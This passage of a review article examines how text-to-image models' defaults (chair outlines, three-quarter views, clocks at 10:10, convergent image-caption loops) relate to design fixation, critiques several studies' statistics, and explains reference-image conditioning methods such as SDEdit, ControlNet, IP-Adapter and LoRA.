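where U is the number of different words found only in one set and S the number found in both. They report 78.2% for Red Dot and 67.4% for ChatGPT. But S is 86 for both sets, since a shared word is by definition in both. The formula therefore reduces to P = 1 − 86/N, where N is the size of the vocabulary, and the set with more words always wins. Red Dot had 398 different words and ChatGPT had 266.

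Red Dot also had more text, with 1,104 uses of such words against 712, and longer texts contain more distinct words. The number of distinct words per use is almost the same (0.36 and 0.37). That ratio favours shorter texts, so a fair comparison would draw 712 uses at random from the Red Dot descriptions and count the distinct words among them. As it stands, the novelty figure isn't evidence that ChatGPT repeated itself more.

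Chen and colleagues' descriptions of the pictures are more useful to a designer than either set of numbers. Midjourney often kept a standard ergonomic chair and changed only its surface, covering it in Mondrian's colour blocks or a jigsaw pattern. Sometimes it replaced a part with something striking that had no obvious way of working, such as a folding fan for the back. Armrests and bases hardly varied, and prompts about LED lights, feathers and a spider's web led to similar colours. One possible explanation is that "office chair" determines the outline in the early steps of generation and the rest of the prompt mostly affects the later ones, but Chen and colleagues did not look inside the model.

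### The three-quarter view

Only 2 of the 96 chairs appeared in front view, and most of the others stood at about 45 degrees to the camera. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, but they don't report the angles in the Red Dot pictures. Product photographers presumably like the same angle, since it shows the seat, back and an armrest at once, so Midjourney may only be reproducing that convention. Either way, someone who judges a chair from these pictures will rarely see it from behind.

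*Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026) includes a pilot analysis of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, in which front views were over-represented and side and back views under-represented. Because of this skew, systems that build a 3D object from an image model's output tend to put a second front where the back should be.

Specifying a viewpoint in the prompt doesn't always produce it. *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens* (Lu, Fowlkes and Berg, 2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked for a white sedan at three different angles to the left or right of the front view, gave nearly the same orientation each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image often failed to produce a view from behind that the prompt described in detail. The paper shows these failures as examples, without a success rate, and both systems now have successors.

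Lu and colleagues then described the camera with five numbers instead of words, covering its direction, height, distance and tilt. They trained a small network to turn these numbers into an extra token beside the object's name. The training pictures included 120 views of each of 3,111 digital 3D objects. The resulting model missed the requested direction by a median of 7.6 degrees and a mean of 18.1, so a minority of pictures must have been badly wrong.

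Adding this control reduced the share of objects drawn in the requested colour from 93% to 77%. The experiment suggests that the words were part of the problem, but it doesn't prove that the original model could already draw those views, because the training also changed the picture generator.

### Pictures made from descriptions of pictures

Default subjects and styles are easiest to see when a system keeps working from its own output. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. Stable Diffusion generated an image from a prompt, LLaVA described the image in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. They chose 100 starting prompts to be as different as possible and ran each one at seven temperatures, which control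 how random LLaVA's wording is, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents during a fragile peace deal. The scene turned into people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Other runs ended in stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made the descriptions change more from round to round, but the runs still ended in the same kinds of scenes.

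The widely quoted figure of 12 motifs comes from software that sorted the final descriptions into groups. Hintze and colleagues chose the number of groups beyond which adding more improved the fit only slightly. This gave roughly 15 to 20 groups for runs at a single temperature and 12 for all 700 runs together. They take the lower number as a sign that the temperatures share endpoints, but the full set can't contain fewer kinds of picture than one of its parts. The figure of 12 therefore depends on the method and is not a count of what the models can produce. Some of the groups are also very broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The drift towards stock subjects is clear enough, but the abstract's phrase "nearly identical visuals" is too strong.

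Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with every pairing of four picture generators and four describing models, running each pairing 40 times. The runs again ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the choice of generator for 0.2%. The generator could still affect where a run ends up, which these percentages don't measure. All four generators are older than the current commercial ones.

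Repeated description produces this drift because 50 words can't hold everything in a picture. Suppose a chair has three legs, and there is a 90% chance in each round that LLaVA mentions this and Stable Diffusion draws it. The detail has a 12% chance of surviving 20 rounds without a break (0.9²⁰), and almost no chance of surviving 100. Once it has gone, the generator fills the gap with its default. If g is the chance per round that the detail comes back by accident and l the chance of losing it, the long-run share of pictures with three legs is

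g / (g + l)

With g = 0.005 and l = 0.1, that is about 5%, regardless of the first prompt. The prompt's influence fades, leaving the tendencies of the two models. LLaVA was instructed to give a description in "vivid, artistic terms", which may have added to the drama.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that, in most cases, successive pictures of people showing emotions were already very similar from the second round of the loop onwards.

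A designer's session differs from such a loop because the designer remembers the brief. If the brief calls for three legs, the designer can ask for them again each round, reject a picture without them, or keep the one strange result out of twenty. This greatly raises g in the formula. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the lack of human feedback may be a key cause of the convergence, but they didn't test a version with a person in the loop. Their result is most relevant to automated pipelines in which one model writes prompts from another's pictures. Designers come closer to that setup when they paste in a model's descriptions without reading them, as some of Chen and colleagues' participants more or less did.

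### Why unusual combinations fail

Prompting for something other than the default works less well when the combination is rare. One of the ten chair designers described a chair with a neck brace, and Midjourney failed to draw the brace properly. In *Inpaint Biases*, Myung and Park (2024) got good pictures when the prompt asked only for blue bananas, but worse ones when it added red apples. When they asked for a river of dark chocolate, the river came out blue. The paper shows examples but gives no success rates.

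Nearly every banana in the training pictures is yellow or green, so a network can predict the colour from the word "banana" alone. It sees few examples in which another word changes that colour. When blue bananas are the only objects in the prompt, "blue" can apply only to them. If the prompt adds apples, the network must also match each colour to the right fruit, and it can easily default to the usual colours. A chair with a neck brace is difficult for a different reason. The network must combine a part learned from medical pictures with a chair, which almost never has one.

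Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*. They wrote 1,092 scenes that follow the ordinary laws of nature or society, then changed a law in each. One version of each changed scene spelled out what the picture should show, and another left the model to work it out. Every model, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, scored lower on the changed scenes. SANA 1.5's score fell from 0.82 to 0.35 even when the prompt spelled out the result. The scoring exaggerates the fall somewhat, because a model that failed an ordinary scene automatically got zero for its changed versions.

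Lei and colleagues got better scores when they replaced common nouns with descriptions of the same things, which suggests that the noun itself leads the model to produce the usual look. A designer might therefore get better results by describing a seat, a support and a back than by typing "office chair".

Models have also improved quickly. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT the same 17 prompts in November 2024 and July 2025, with up to three attempts at each and feedback between attempts. Failures fell from 11 to 4. By July it could draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but an aeroplane with eagle's wings still had its ordinary wings too. One designer's trouble with a neck brace in an older version of Midjourney is therefore weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

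### Clocks that don't show ten past ten

Clocks offer better evidence about current models, because anyone can check whether the hands are right. Watch advertisements nearly always show 10:10, and so do many generated clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open models with prompts for particular times. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position. Choosing at random from the 720 possible times would succeed in about 0.4% of cases, so the requested time had almost no effect.

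*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) reports a similar test of 52 models, run in October 2026, using pictures of three clocks. When the prompt mentioned no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most recent models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. They got all three right in 34% of the pictures, allowing five minutes of error for the minute hand. The results behind that average vary widely, as these from one of the two platforms show.

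| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time | Pictures with all three requested times right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 8 of 54 | 18 of 18 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 46 of 54 | 18 of 18 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 46 of 54 | 16 of 18 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 54 of 54 | 3 of 18 |
| Flux.3 | 53 of 54 | 0 of 18 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 2 of 54 | 0 of 18 |

Some late-2026 models can therefore draw the requested time reliably, while others still fail on every attempt. The reliable ones include Sunburst, which Willison (2026) takes to be the stronger of the two models OpenAI released with ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September.

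The table also shows that a strong default and poor control are separate problems, so a designer can't reliably tell from a model's defaults how well it will follow a request. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but it drew any of the three times on request. Ideogram 4.5 hardly ever drew 10:10, yet it never got all three requested times right.

Describing the position of each hand in words worked no better than giving the time in digits, with 30% of the pictures fully right. In an earlier trial, six pictures had the requested time printed on the dial, for example in the date window, while the hands still showed 10:10.

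Training data probably explains why models draw clocks at 10:10 even when the prompt asks for another time. If captions seldom give the time and most clocks show 10:10, a network can usually place the hands correctly from the word "clock" alone, so training does little to teach it what "6:50" looks like. Stronger guidance wouldn't help much, because it amplifies the prompt's effect on the image, and the requested time has hardly any effect to amplify.

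Güzelant and colleagues' remedy fits this account. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clocks with varied, known hand positions and supplied each angle θ as the pair (sin θ, cos θ). This encoding puts 359 degrees next to 0, as on a real dial, even though the numbers 359 and 0 are far apart. Accuracy rose from under 1% to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks.

Although most designers can't retrain a model, many can attach a picture. When Cazzaniga added a simple drawing of the three dials to the written description, the 18 recent models that accept such a drawing got 75% of pictures fully correct, compared with 38% when they had only digits. MAI Image 2.5 went from 0 of 9 correct to 9 of 9, while Flux.2 Max got only 3 of 9 right with the drawing. Some models also copied the drawing's flat, plain dials, despite the instruction to use it only for the hands.

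## How designers become fixated on generated pictures

Researchers studied design fixation long before text-to-image models existed. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith of Texas A&M University published experiments in which engineers designed a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. Some received only a written brief, while others also received a drawing of a possible solution. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, recount that the engineers who had seen a drawing tended to repeat its main features, even when told to avoid particular ones.

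The drawings had deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the brief. The brief for the coffee cup, for example, ruled out straws and mouthpieces. Without such flaws the results would have been hard to interpret, because a designer may sensibly choose to copy a good feature, whereas someone who copies a forbidden one probably hasn't made a choice. The participants were final-year students and practising engineers, and according to *Design fixation: a cognitive model* they received the drawing on the pretext that it showed the format for their answers.

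People with and without a drawing produced similar numbers of designs, so the drawing seems to have changed which ideas they had more than how many. Knowing about a flaw didn't reliably stop people from copying it, although a later study by Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) found that telling people to avoid the bad features eliminated the copying. Most experiments since 1991 have looked at the early stage in which designers generate ideas, and Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso warn that the results may not apply to the rest of a project.

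### From the prompt to the sketch

With a text-to-image model, fixation can begin before any picture appears, because the designer first has to put a half-formed idea into words. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked people to sketch avatars for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot, and showed them a cute robot as an example. Twenty participants could use Midjourney for inspiration. They wrote 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words each. Of these, 44% contained a word from the brief, such as "kind", and 57% contained "robot" or "chatbot". Only 39 prompts contained neither.

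Midjourney returned four pictures per prompt, and 206 of the 468 showed humanoid robots similar to the example. The participants had asked for many of these robots, but a prompt such as "kind loving caring robot" doesn't specify whether the robot has arms or a face. Those details must have come from Midjourney's defaults, which were apparently similar to the choices the researchers made when they drew the example.

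Generated pictures also look finished. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suspect that the detail and polish of Midjourney's pictures encouraged copying, and cite earlier research in which designers fixated less when they saw only part of a photograph. Song (2026), in *Fixation by Design*, makes a similar argument based on teaching at Harvard's Graduate School of Design. Early in a project, designers work out what the problem is by trying to solve it. An image tool gives them a photorealistic solution before they have done that, so their thinking about structure, materials and use starts from the picture.

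Song says a student tends to arrive in class with a promising but unresolved idea for a space, generate an image of it, and forty minutes later be refining a Midjourney render. By then the student has often forgotten the best part of the original idea, and a close deadline makes it hard to start again. When students go on to build a physical model, their first attempt is almost always a 3D print, even if the instructions call for other materials. Song thinks the plastic lets them put off questions about how anyone would build the design.

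These are one teacher's observations, without a comparison group. Students also spent whole afternoons refining their first sketch before image generators existed, and we can't tell from Song's account whether they now do so more. The account does suggest a mechanism that short experiments could easily miss, which is that a designer who has spent an hour on one render has a reason to keep it regardless of its quality.

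### The avatar experiment

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues' full experiment had 60 participants, mostly students, with an average age of 26. All had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in the industry. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three conditions: no support, Google Image Search, or Midjourney V4, the default version in May 2023. Everyone saw the example robot and had 20 minutes to sketch as many different avatars as possible on paper.

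The example had 14 features that the researchers had picked out in advance. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment checked each sketch for them. Raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 clusters of similar ideas. Four measures came out of this:

fixation score = features shared with the example / 14

fluency = number of sketches

variety = (k − 1) / (83 − 1)

originality = 1 − m / 59

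Here k is the number of clusters that a participant's sketches fall into, and m is the number of the other 59 participants who had an idea in the same cluster. A robot that shares its eyes, mouth, ears, arms and legs with the example has a fixation score of 5/14, or 0.36. If the participant's sketches fall into four clusters, the variety score is 3/82, or 0.04. If six other participants drew something in the robot's cluster, the robot's originality is 1 − 6/59, or 0.90.

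A high fixation score doesn't necessarily mean a design is bad. Jansson and Smith's example designs contained flaws, so copying them looked like a mistake. But most characters have eyes and a mouth, and an avatar for a friendly chatbot probably should too.

The researchers estimated the effects with Bayesian statistical models. The table shows each effect relative to no support, with an interval that has an 89% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

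| Measure | Image search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation (probit scale) | 0.27 [0.05, 0.48] | 0.32 [0.11, 0.54] |
| Fluency (log scale) | −0.49 [−0.88, −0.10] | −0.21 [−0.66, 0.26] |
| Variety (log scale) | −0.39 [−0.84, 0.06] | −0.29 [−0.74, 0.17] |
| Originality (0 to 1) | −0.01 [−0.04, 0.01] | −0.03 [−0.06, −0.01] |

The paper lists the upper limit for variety with image search as −0.06. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.06, because the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.28 and the interval should be roughly symmetrical.

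The probit scale uses the normal curve to turn any number into a share between 0 and 1. The estimate without support was −0.71, which corresponds to 24% of the example's features, or 3.3 out of 14. Adding 0.32 for Midjourney gives −0.39, which corresponds to 35%, or 4.9 features. With image search, the share is 33%, or 4.6 features. On the log scale, −0.21 means about 19% fewer sketches, and −0.49 means about 39% fewer.

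### Midjourney against image search

A typical sketch made with Midjourney had about one and a half more of the robot's features than one made without support, but only about a quarter of a feature more than one made with Google. Overlapping intervals don't by themselves rule out a difference between the two tools, but a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations puts the difference at 0.05, with an 89% interval from about −0.16 to 0.26. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that looking at pictures during the task increased copying, but almost no evidence that generated pictures increased it more than found ones.

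Midjourney's estimated effects on fluency and variety were milder than those of image search, and both of its intervals include zero. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues conclude that Midjourney led to lower fluency and variety than "a conventional image search or no inspiration support", but their estimates don't support the comparison with image search. The effect on originality is clearer but tiny, a fall from 0.86 to 0.83, which they call negligible.

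The paper gives a Bayes factor for each effect, and these factors are also easy to misread. It describes 3.2, the factor for Midjourney's effect on fluency, as "substantial" evidence. The probability that this effect was negative is 76%, and 76 to 24 is odds of 3.2 to 1. The factors therefore seem to be the odds that an effect has one sign and not the other, and many people would not call 76% substantial. For fixation, the factors were 124 with Midjourney and 42 with image search, so Midjourney's effect looks three times as strong, although the two estimates are nearly the same size.

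Later papers repeat the stronger reading. *FocusGen* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring visual designs, cites the experiment as showing that image generators increase fixation compared with traditional sources of inspiration. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely too much on generated results.

Midjourney users produced less partly because they had less time to draw. Midjourney took a while to return its pictures, and people aren't drawing while they write prompts or scroll through search results. When the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent sketching, the estimate for Midjourney's effect on fluency changed from −0.21 to 0.10, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.58. Midjourney users may therefore have drawn just as fast as the others while they were sketching. A designer with a week instead of 20 minutes would barely notice the delay, so the fluency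 result probably has little bearing on longer projects.

### Fixation displacement

The fixation score counts only features that a drawing shares with the researchers' example robot, so it misses copying from anything else. One participant typed "goddess" into Midjourney, a prompt unrelated to the robot, and then drew three women's faces that closely resembled the pictures on the screen. A face with eyes, a mouth and ears shares three features with the robot and scores 3/14, or 0.21. That is lower than the typical score of someone who had no pictures to look at, so by this measure the participant was not fixated.

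Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement, in which the designer moves away from the first example but becomes attached to the generated pictures. Another participant described their approach in an interview as "copy it and then tweak it a little bit". But one participant began with prompts such as "dragon", went on to a robot modelled on Einstein, dropped that too and finished with an abstract design unlike the example.

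The researchers observed displacement in a few sequences of pictures and sketches, but didn't count how often it happened. They did compare each sketch's fixation score with the score for the set of pictures the participant had seen just before drawing it. Across 82 sketches, the two scores had a correlation of 0.56. Copying would produce such a correlation, but so would a participant who had already settled on a robot, asked Midjourney for robots and then drew one. The sketches also came from at most 20 people, so they are not 82 independent pieces of evidence.

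*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) raises a related problem for researchers who try to learn what people want by having them build prototypes with generative AI. If participants become attached to what the system produces, some features of their prototypes may reflect the system's tendencies rather than their own needs.

### How to test whether a model's defaults cause fixation

The avatar experiment can't show that training-data bias caused anyone's fixation. The researchers didn't vary or measure Midjourney's defaults, and their main score counts copying from a drawing they made themselves. The results would look the same if Midjourney had no biases and people simply tended to draw what they had just seen.

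*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) proposes that a model's training data as a whole now fixate designers as Jansson and Smith's example did, except that every designer using the model sees versions of the same example. The theory is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment that changes only the model's defaults.

Office chairs would suit an experiment on whether designers copy the features that are most common in generated pictures. Researchers would first count the kinds of base a model draws when the prompt asks only for an office chair. If 95% of the chairs had five-star bases on castors, the researchers would use the same model to make three sets of pictures: one with five-star bases on 95% of the chairs, one with several kinds of base in equal numbers, and one in which 95% of the chairs were cantilevers. The sets would have to match in sharpness, lighting and general appeal.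 Designers would be randomly assigned to see one of the sets or no pictures, and would then sketch a chair of their own without seeing any other examples. People who didn't know which set each designer had seen would record the bases in the sketches.

The set of mostly cantilever chairs matters because designers have defaults too. They have sat on chairs with five-star bases for most of their working lives, so someone who draws one after seeing Midjourney's pictures might have drawn one anyway. If designers who saw mostly cantilevers drew more of them than the other groups did, the pictures would be the likely cause.

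If 70% of the designers who saw the usual chairs drew a five-star base, compared with 50% of those who saw the balanced set, the model's default would account for a rise of 20 percentage points. The researchers would need about 90 designers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 per group, as in the avatar experiment, they could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 40 points or more.

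Another group could look at product photographs with the same mix of bases, which would show whether generated pictures fixate people more than found ones. To test the effect of training data, researchers would also have to train two versions of a model on collections that differed only in their share of each base, and let designers write their own prompts. Designers who want a cantilever can ask for one, which might weaken the default's effect. *Innovating with Generative AI* suggests also varying the pictures by having the model respond as a particular kind of person, such as "a software engineer who collects stamps". Researchers would have to check that this changed the chairs and not just the decoration around them.

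### Studies in which designers did better with AI

Other experiments have found clear benefits. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, mostly students and recent graduates, design social media advertisements for a university research group. Each participant worked for 25 minutes with ChatGPT, which generated pictures with DALL-E 3, and for 25 minutes without AI, using software such as Photoshop or Canva. Half started with AI. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, and 155 online volunteers rated the 105 resulting advertisements without knowing how the participants had made them.

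The clients found the advertisements made with AI more creative (estimated effect 0.81, standard error 0.18) and more unconventional (1.30, standard error 0.19). They rated usefulness (0.02, standard error 0.16) and fit with the group's brand about the same with or without AI. The volunteers agreed with the clients on every point they rated except visual appeal, where the volunteers preferred the AI versions and the clients saw no clear difference. Several clients complained that the AI advertisements were too busy or had illegible text. Of the 36 participants, 17 chose an AI-supported design as their best.

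After each session, Fu and colleagues also asked participants to list unusual uses for everyday objects, a common test of divergent thinking. Using AI made no difference overall. The 12 people who had never designed with AI listed an average of 14.3 uses after the AI session and 12.5 after the session without AI, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons and may be due to chance.

Hou, Wang and colleagues, in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, studied coming up with ideas separately from carrying them out. In a laboratory, 192 students, 84 of them studying design, designed a poster for a rural county in China. Some had an early version of Stable Diffusion while generating ideas, some while turning one idea into a finished poster, some in both stages and some in neither. In a second experiment, 120 professional designers advertised a farm product under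 the same four conditions, using the much newer Midjourney V6.1. Three design professionals rated the work from each stage on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Designers and stage with AI | Effect on novelty | Extra time in that stage |
|---|---|---|
| All students, ideas only | 1.32 | 7.6 minutes |
| Professionals, ideas only | 2.71 | 12.0 minutes |
| Students of other subjects, finishing only | 0.62 | 1.0 minute |
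| Design students, finishing only | 0.24 | 13.2 minutes |
| Professionals, finishing only | 0.60 | 14.6 minutes |

For the finishing stage, novelty means how much designers improved since the ideas stage, compared with designers who never had AI. The effects on novelty in that stage for design students and professionals could be due to chance, and so could the one extra minute for students of other subjects.

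AI helped everyone in the ideas stage. Hou and colleagues conclude that in the finishing stage it helped novices but only slowed experts down. The slowdown is convincing because it appeared in both experiments, but the evidence for a difference in benefit is weaker. The professionals improved in novelty almost as much as the novices (0.60 versus 0.62), but their improvement was not statistically significant because the estimate was less precise. Among the students, the difference in novelty between novices and design students could also be due to chance, although they differed significantly on a separate rating of visual complexity.

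They attribute the slowdown to "expertise fixation", an attachment to one's usual way of working. Their evidence is that experts with AI made more revisions while finishing a design, 16.3 against 13.0 among the professionals. Experts might also revise more because the generated picture has more flaws, or because they notice more of them. In either case, someone who keeps changing a generated picture is not fixated on it in the sense the avatar experiment measured.

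*Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) compared AI support with working alongside another designer and with a set of ready-made pictures, and tracked participants' eye movements. During idea generation, participants reported lower mental demand with AI than with human collaboration, and ratings of novelty "trended higher", which usually means the difference was not statistically significant. Their eyes also travelled a shorter path with AI. The researchers interpret this as more efficient searching, but looking at fewer alternatives could also shorten the path. In the later stage, AI helped with novelty and elaboration, while the ready-made pictures helped people resolve their designs.

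### Why the results disagree

Neither the stage of the work nor expertise explains the disagreement. Avatar sketching is idea generation, the stage in which Hou and colleagues found the largest gains, and novices, design students and professionals all gained in that stage.

The kind of work participants handed in matters more. The people designing avatars drew them by hand, so Midjourney could help only by giving them ideas. In the advertisement experiment, and at least in the finishing stage of the poster experiment, a generated picture could become part of the design, so raters were judging the generator's rendering as well as the designer's thinking. This may also explain some of the gains in the ideas stage, if participants with AI submitted rendered pictures while the others submitted rough sketches. In line with this, professionals who had AI only for ideas were 2.7 points ahead on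 novelty after that stage, but they improved by 1.1 points less than the others while finishing, which reduced their lead to about 1.6.

The experiments also measured different things. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues compared sketches with an example and with one another, while the other researchers had people rate how novel or creative each design was. A rater can find an advertisement striking without considering whether its bright colours and crowded layout were copied from the first picture ChatGPT produced. Fu and colleagues noticed bright colours and complex compositions recurring across the AI-supported advertisements and suggest that a common "AI style" may be emerging, but they didn't measure it.

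Even before generative AI, designers who copied more from examples could also produce more novel ideas. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples, and covered fewer categories, but that their ideas were more novel. If an example is unusual, ideas that resemble it can be more novel too. A generated picture may also lead to more novel work from a designer whose own first idea was dull.

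In Hou and colleagues' screen recordings, professional designers tried 3.7 ideas on average when they had AI for the ideas stage and 1.9 when they didn't, but they took about one idea forward in both cases (1.15 and 1.08). The researchers did not report how different the ideas were from each other, so it is unclear whether the extra ideas widened the search. Four posters with the same layout and different colour schemes, for example, might count as four ideas. The researchers also showed everyone examples of poster ideas before the experiment, so counting how many features of those examples reappeared in the finished posters would measure fixation with and without AI.

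## How a reference image enters the generation process

A reference image can specify details that are hard to put into words. Suppose a designer needs a poster of a market trader and has a photograph of the cloth the trader should wear. A prompt such as "blue cloth with white diamonds" could describe many cloths besides the one in the photograph. How closely the cloth in the poster matches the photograph depends on how the system converts the photograph into input for the image generator.

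### Adding the reference to the formula

With r for the reference image, the earlier formula for an unspecified feature a becomes

p(x | c, r) = Σₐ p(a | c, r) · p(x | a, c, r)

In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) trained a model to approximate the probability distribution of images given a text prompt and a reference image. Without a reference image, it works as an ordinary text-to-image model.

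The generator doesn't usually receive the photograph itself. It receives something made from it, such as an outline, a list of numbers or a caption. If h(r) stands for that intermediate version, then

p(a | c, r) = p(a | c, h(r))

and the generator cannot distinguish two cloths that have the same h(r). When the reference shows a feature clearly and h(r) preserves it, the probability of the value shown is close to 1. When the reference doesn't show the feature, or h(r) loses it, the probabilities stay close to p(a | c), the model's defaults.

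Between these extremes, the strength of the default matters. A model that weighed the evidence perfectly would follow Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of one value over another by how much better the first explains h(r). Suppose a model by default draws 95 five-star chair bases for every 5 cantilevers. A sharp side view that fits a cantilever 1,000 times better than a five-star base would raise the share of cantilevers from 5% to 98%. A murky photograph that fits a cantilever only 10 times better would raise it to 34%, so most of the chairs would still have five-star bases. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows how a strong default can override an ambiguous reference.

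### Starting from a partly noised copy

Instead of starting a diffusion model from pure noise, Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, started it from the user's picture with some noise added:

starting picture = r + σ(t₀) · z

Here z is random noise and σ(t₀) is its strength, which grows with t₀. At t₀ = 0 the output is the user's picture unchanged, and at t₀ = 1 it is a random picture from the model. In between, the model removes the noise as usual, without extra training.

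The user's picture could be a few rough strokes of colour or a crude collage. Adding noise hides the brushwork but leaves the broad arrangement of shapes and colours, and the model fills in realistic detail. More noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the user's picture. Meng and colleagues found a noise level (t₀) between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable starting pictures. A blank white picture needs more noise because no realistic picture is close to it.

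This method therefore mostly determines layout and large areas of colour, the coarse features that also settle early in ordinary generation. It would work poorly for the poster if the designer supplied only the cloth. With little noise, the output would still be a photograph of cloth, but adding enough noise for a trader to appear would probably destroy the pattern. The designer would do better to paste the cloth onto a roughly drawn figure, and could use a mask to keep chosen parts of the picture unchanged.

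### Structural control with edges, depth and poses

*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, a system that separates a picture's structure from its appearance. The user supplies the structure as a map, which software can extract from a photograph. An edge map shows outlines as white lines on black, a depth map shows distance from the camera as brightness, and a pose map shows a person as a stick figure.

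ControlNet leaves Stable Diffusion's own parameters locked. As *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) explains, it adds a trainable copy of the 12 blocks that encode the half-finished picture, along with one middle block. For a single block F, the arrangement is

output = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(h)))

where x is the block's input, h is the encoded map, F′ is the trainable copy, and Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose parameters all start at zero. At the start of training, the second term is therefore zero and the system draws exactly as before. Training then gives the map as much influence as helps the system reproduce its training pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked with fewer than 50,000 training pictures as well as with more than a million.

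A depth map of a cantilever chair seen from behind would determine the base and the viewpoint, two of the most persistent defaults in office chairs, but not the upholstery. For the poster, a pose map would determine how the trader stands without specifying gender, age or skin tone, though a pose can make some of these more likely. An edge map of the cloth would be less useful because it would carry the lines of the pattern without the colours, and would keep those lines where they are in the photograph.

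### Image features in extra attention layers

Colours and general style are easier to transfer with *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an addition to Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP's image encoder summarises the reference image as one list of numbers, and a small network turns that list into four tokens, each the same size as the prompt's tokens.

Stable Diffusion takes in the prompt through cross-attention layers. Each location in the half-finished picture produces a query, and each text token produces a key and a value. The layer compares the queries with the keys and returns an average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best:

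Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. Earlier adapters put image and text tokens through the same layer, which had learned to handle only text. Ye and colleagues gave the image its own keys K′ and values V′ and added the two results:

Z = Attention(Q, K, V) + λ · Attention(Q, K′, V′)

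The number λ is the image weight. At λ = 0, the reference has no effect and the system is the original text-to-image model. Training adjusted only about 22 million new parameters, using about 10 million captioned pictures from LAION-2B and another web collection.

Users have to balance λ against the prompt, because this single weight scales everything the encoder extracts from the reference image. In an invented example, the log-odds that the trader on a poster wears blue and white cloth are −2 + 3λ, and the log-odds that the poster shows the whole trader instead of a close-up of fabric are 3 − 2.5λ. Raising λ makes the blue and white cloth more likely, but it also makes a close-up of fabric more likely.

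| Image weight λ | Blue and white cloth | Whole trader in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 78% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 32% |

At a low weight, the trader usually wears whatever the prompt suggests. At a high weight, the cloth has the right colours, but the poster starts to take on the photograph's framing. Guidance doesn't solve this, because in this method it amplifies the prompt and the reference together.

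Even at the best weight, the poster would probably show a similar cloth instead of the one in the photograph. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter reproduces content and style but not the exact subject. They also built a version that uses 16 tokens to draw on finer details from the encoder. Its pictures were closer to the reference, but it also picked up the reference's spatial layout, which they think may reduce variety.

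### Fine-tuning on a few pictures

Another approach is to teach the model the cloth before writing the prompt. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, describe several versions of this. Textual Inversion leaves the model alone and learns the numbers for one new word. DreamBooth trains the model itself to associate a unique word with the subject. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is now a common and cheaper way to do this. It leaves each large grid of parameters W unchanged and learns a small correction,

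W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows contain 16,000 numbers between them instead of a million.

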